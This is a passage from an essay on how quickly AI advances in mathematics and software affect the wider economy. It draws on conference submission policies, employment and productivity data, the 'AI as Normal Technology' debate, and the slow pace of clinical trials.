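STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two meetings and had 1,665 on its public list for 2027. The organisers said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now limit each author to five submissions and ask for a video of an author explaining the work.

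Proof-checking programs take over part of this work. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with formal proofs. But a formal proof can show that a result is true without helping anyone see why. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof. For a later set of discoveries, OpenAI recruited outside experts to examine and explain its models' work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

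How long people remain a bottleneck depends on the purpose of the work. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, they cannot hand the understanding over to machines, however good the machines become. But an engineer who only needs a formula to be right could rely on a machine's check today.

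### The whole economy

None of this stands out in the figures for the whole economy. In 2025, the last full year on record, American output grew by a little over 2%. Output per hour worked grew by 2% to 3%, faster than in most of the 2010s but no faster than around 2000. Some of the growth in output came from building data centres, which is spending on AI rather than work done by AI. These figures predate the mathematical and software results of 2026, so they cannot measure what the newest systems will do.

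AI may have begun to change employment. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

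The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised around it. Interest rates had been rising for a year, and many technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The missing work amounts to only about 1% of American jobs, so even if machines now did all of it, the effect on total output would be hard to detect.

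### Normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow effects of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to use them, and reorganising the economy around them. Fast progress in the first stage does not make the later stages equally fast. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came roughly forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and trained workers to use them.

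A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to test each new tool slowly. Survey data showed that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that such tools were involved in at most 3.5% of working hours.

The record since then supports Narayanan and Kapoor on medicine and cars, where safety tests and public trust have determined the pace of change. It supports them less on mathematics and software. A proof does not need customers, and Sumner could move half a million lines of code without first retraining a workforce. When a computer can test the result, a new method can lead within months to finished work that people would not have attempted.

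In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from July 2025, the writer Scott Alexander argued that people do not wait for institutions to adopt AI, since many doctors and lawyers were already consulting chatbots on their own initiative. This is a good point about individual use, but it does not show that institutions such as hospitals have reorganised around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor clarified later that year that "normal" did not mean small or predictable. In an article with several of their critics, they also accepted that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their thesis is therefore mainly about less capable AI.

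The tasks at which machines already surpass people are unrepresentative. Companies get the best results where a program can try many answers and learn immediately which are right, which is one reason AI advanced early in mathematics, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In a May 2026 email quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared AI companies to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because their most impressive results come from the few areas that suit the technology. Understanding AI raises the possibility that machines will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. So success in mathematics does not show that the same methods will work where feedback is slow or people disagree about what counts as success.

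The small economic effect of narrow machines does not show that a generally superior machine would have a small effect. A narrow machine speeds up one step and leaves the next to people, so the slower steps would keep most of its value from reaching the economy even if a general machine could transform everything. AlphaFold can't choose a disease to treat, design a trial or persuade a regulator. A machine that did all of these better than people would remove many of the delays that followed AlphaFold's predictions.

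A greater-than-human intelligence would still have to wait for results from patients. Trials of drugs for lung scarring usually measure each patient's breathing over about a year, because the disease progresses slowly. Such an intelligence might discover a substance in the blood that shows within weeks whether the drug is working. But before relying on it, doctors would have to follow enough patients for long enough to confirm that the early sign predicts the later result.
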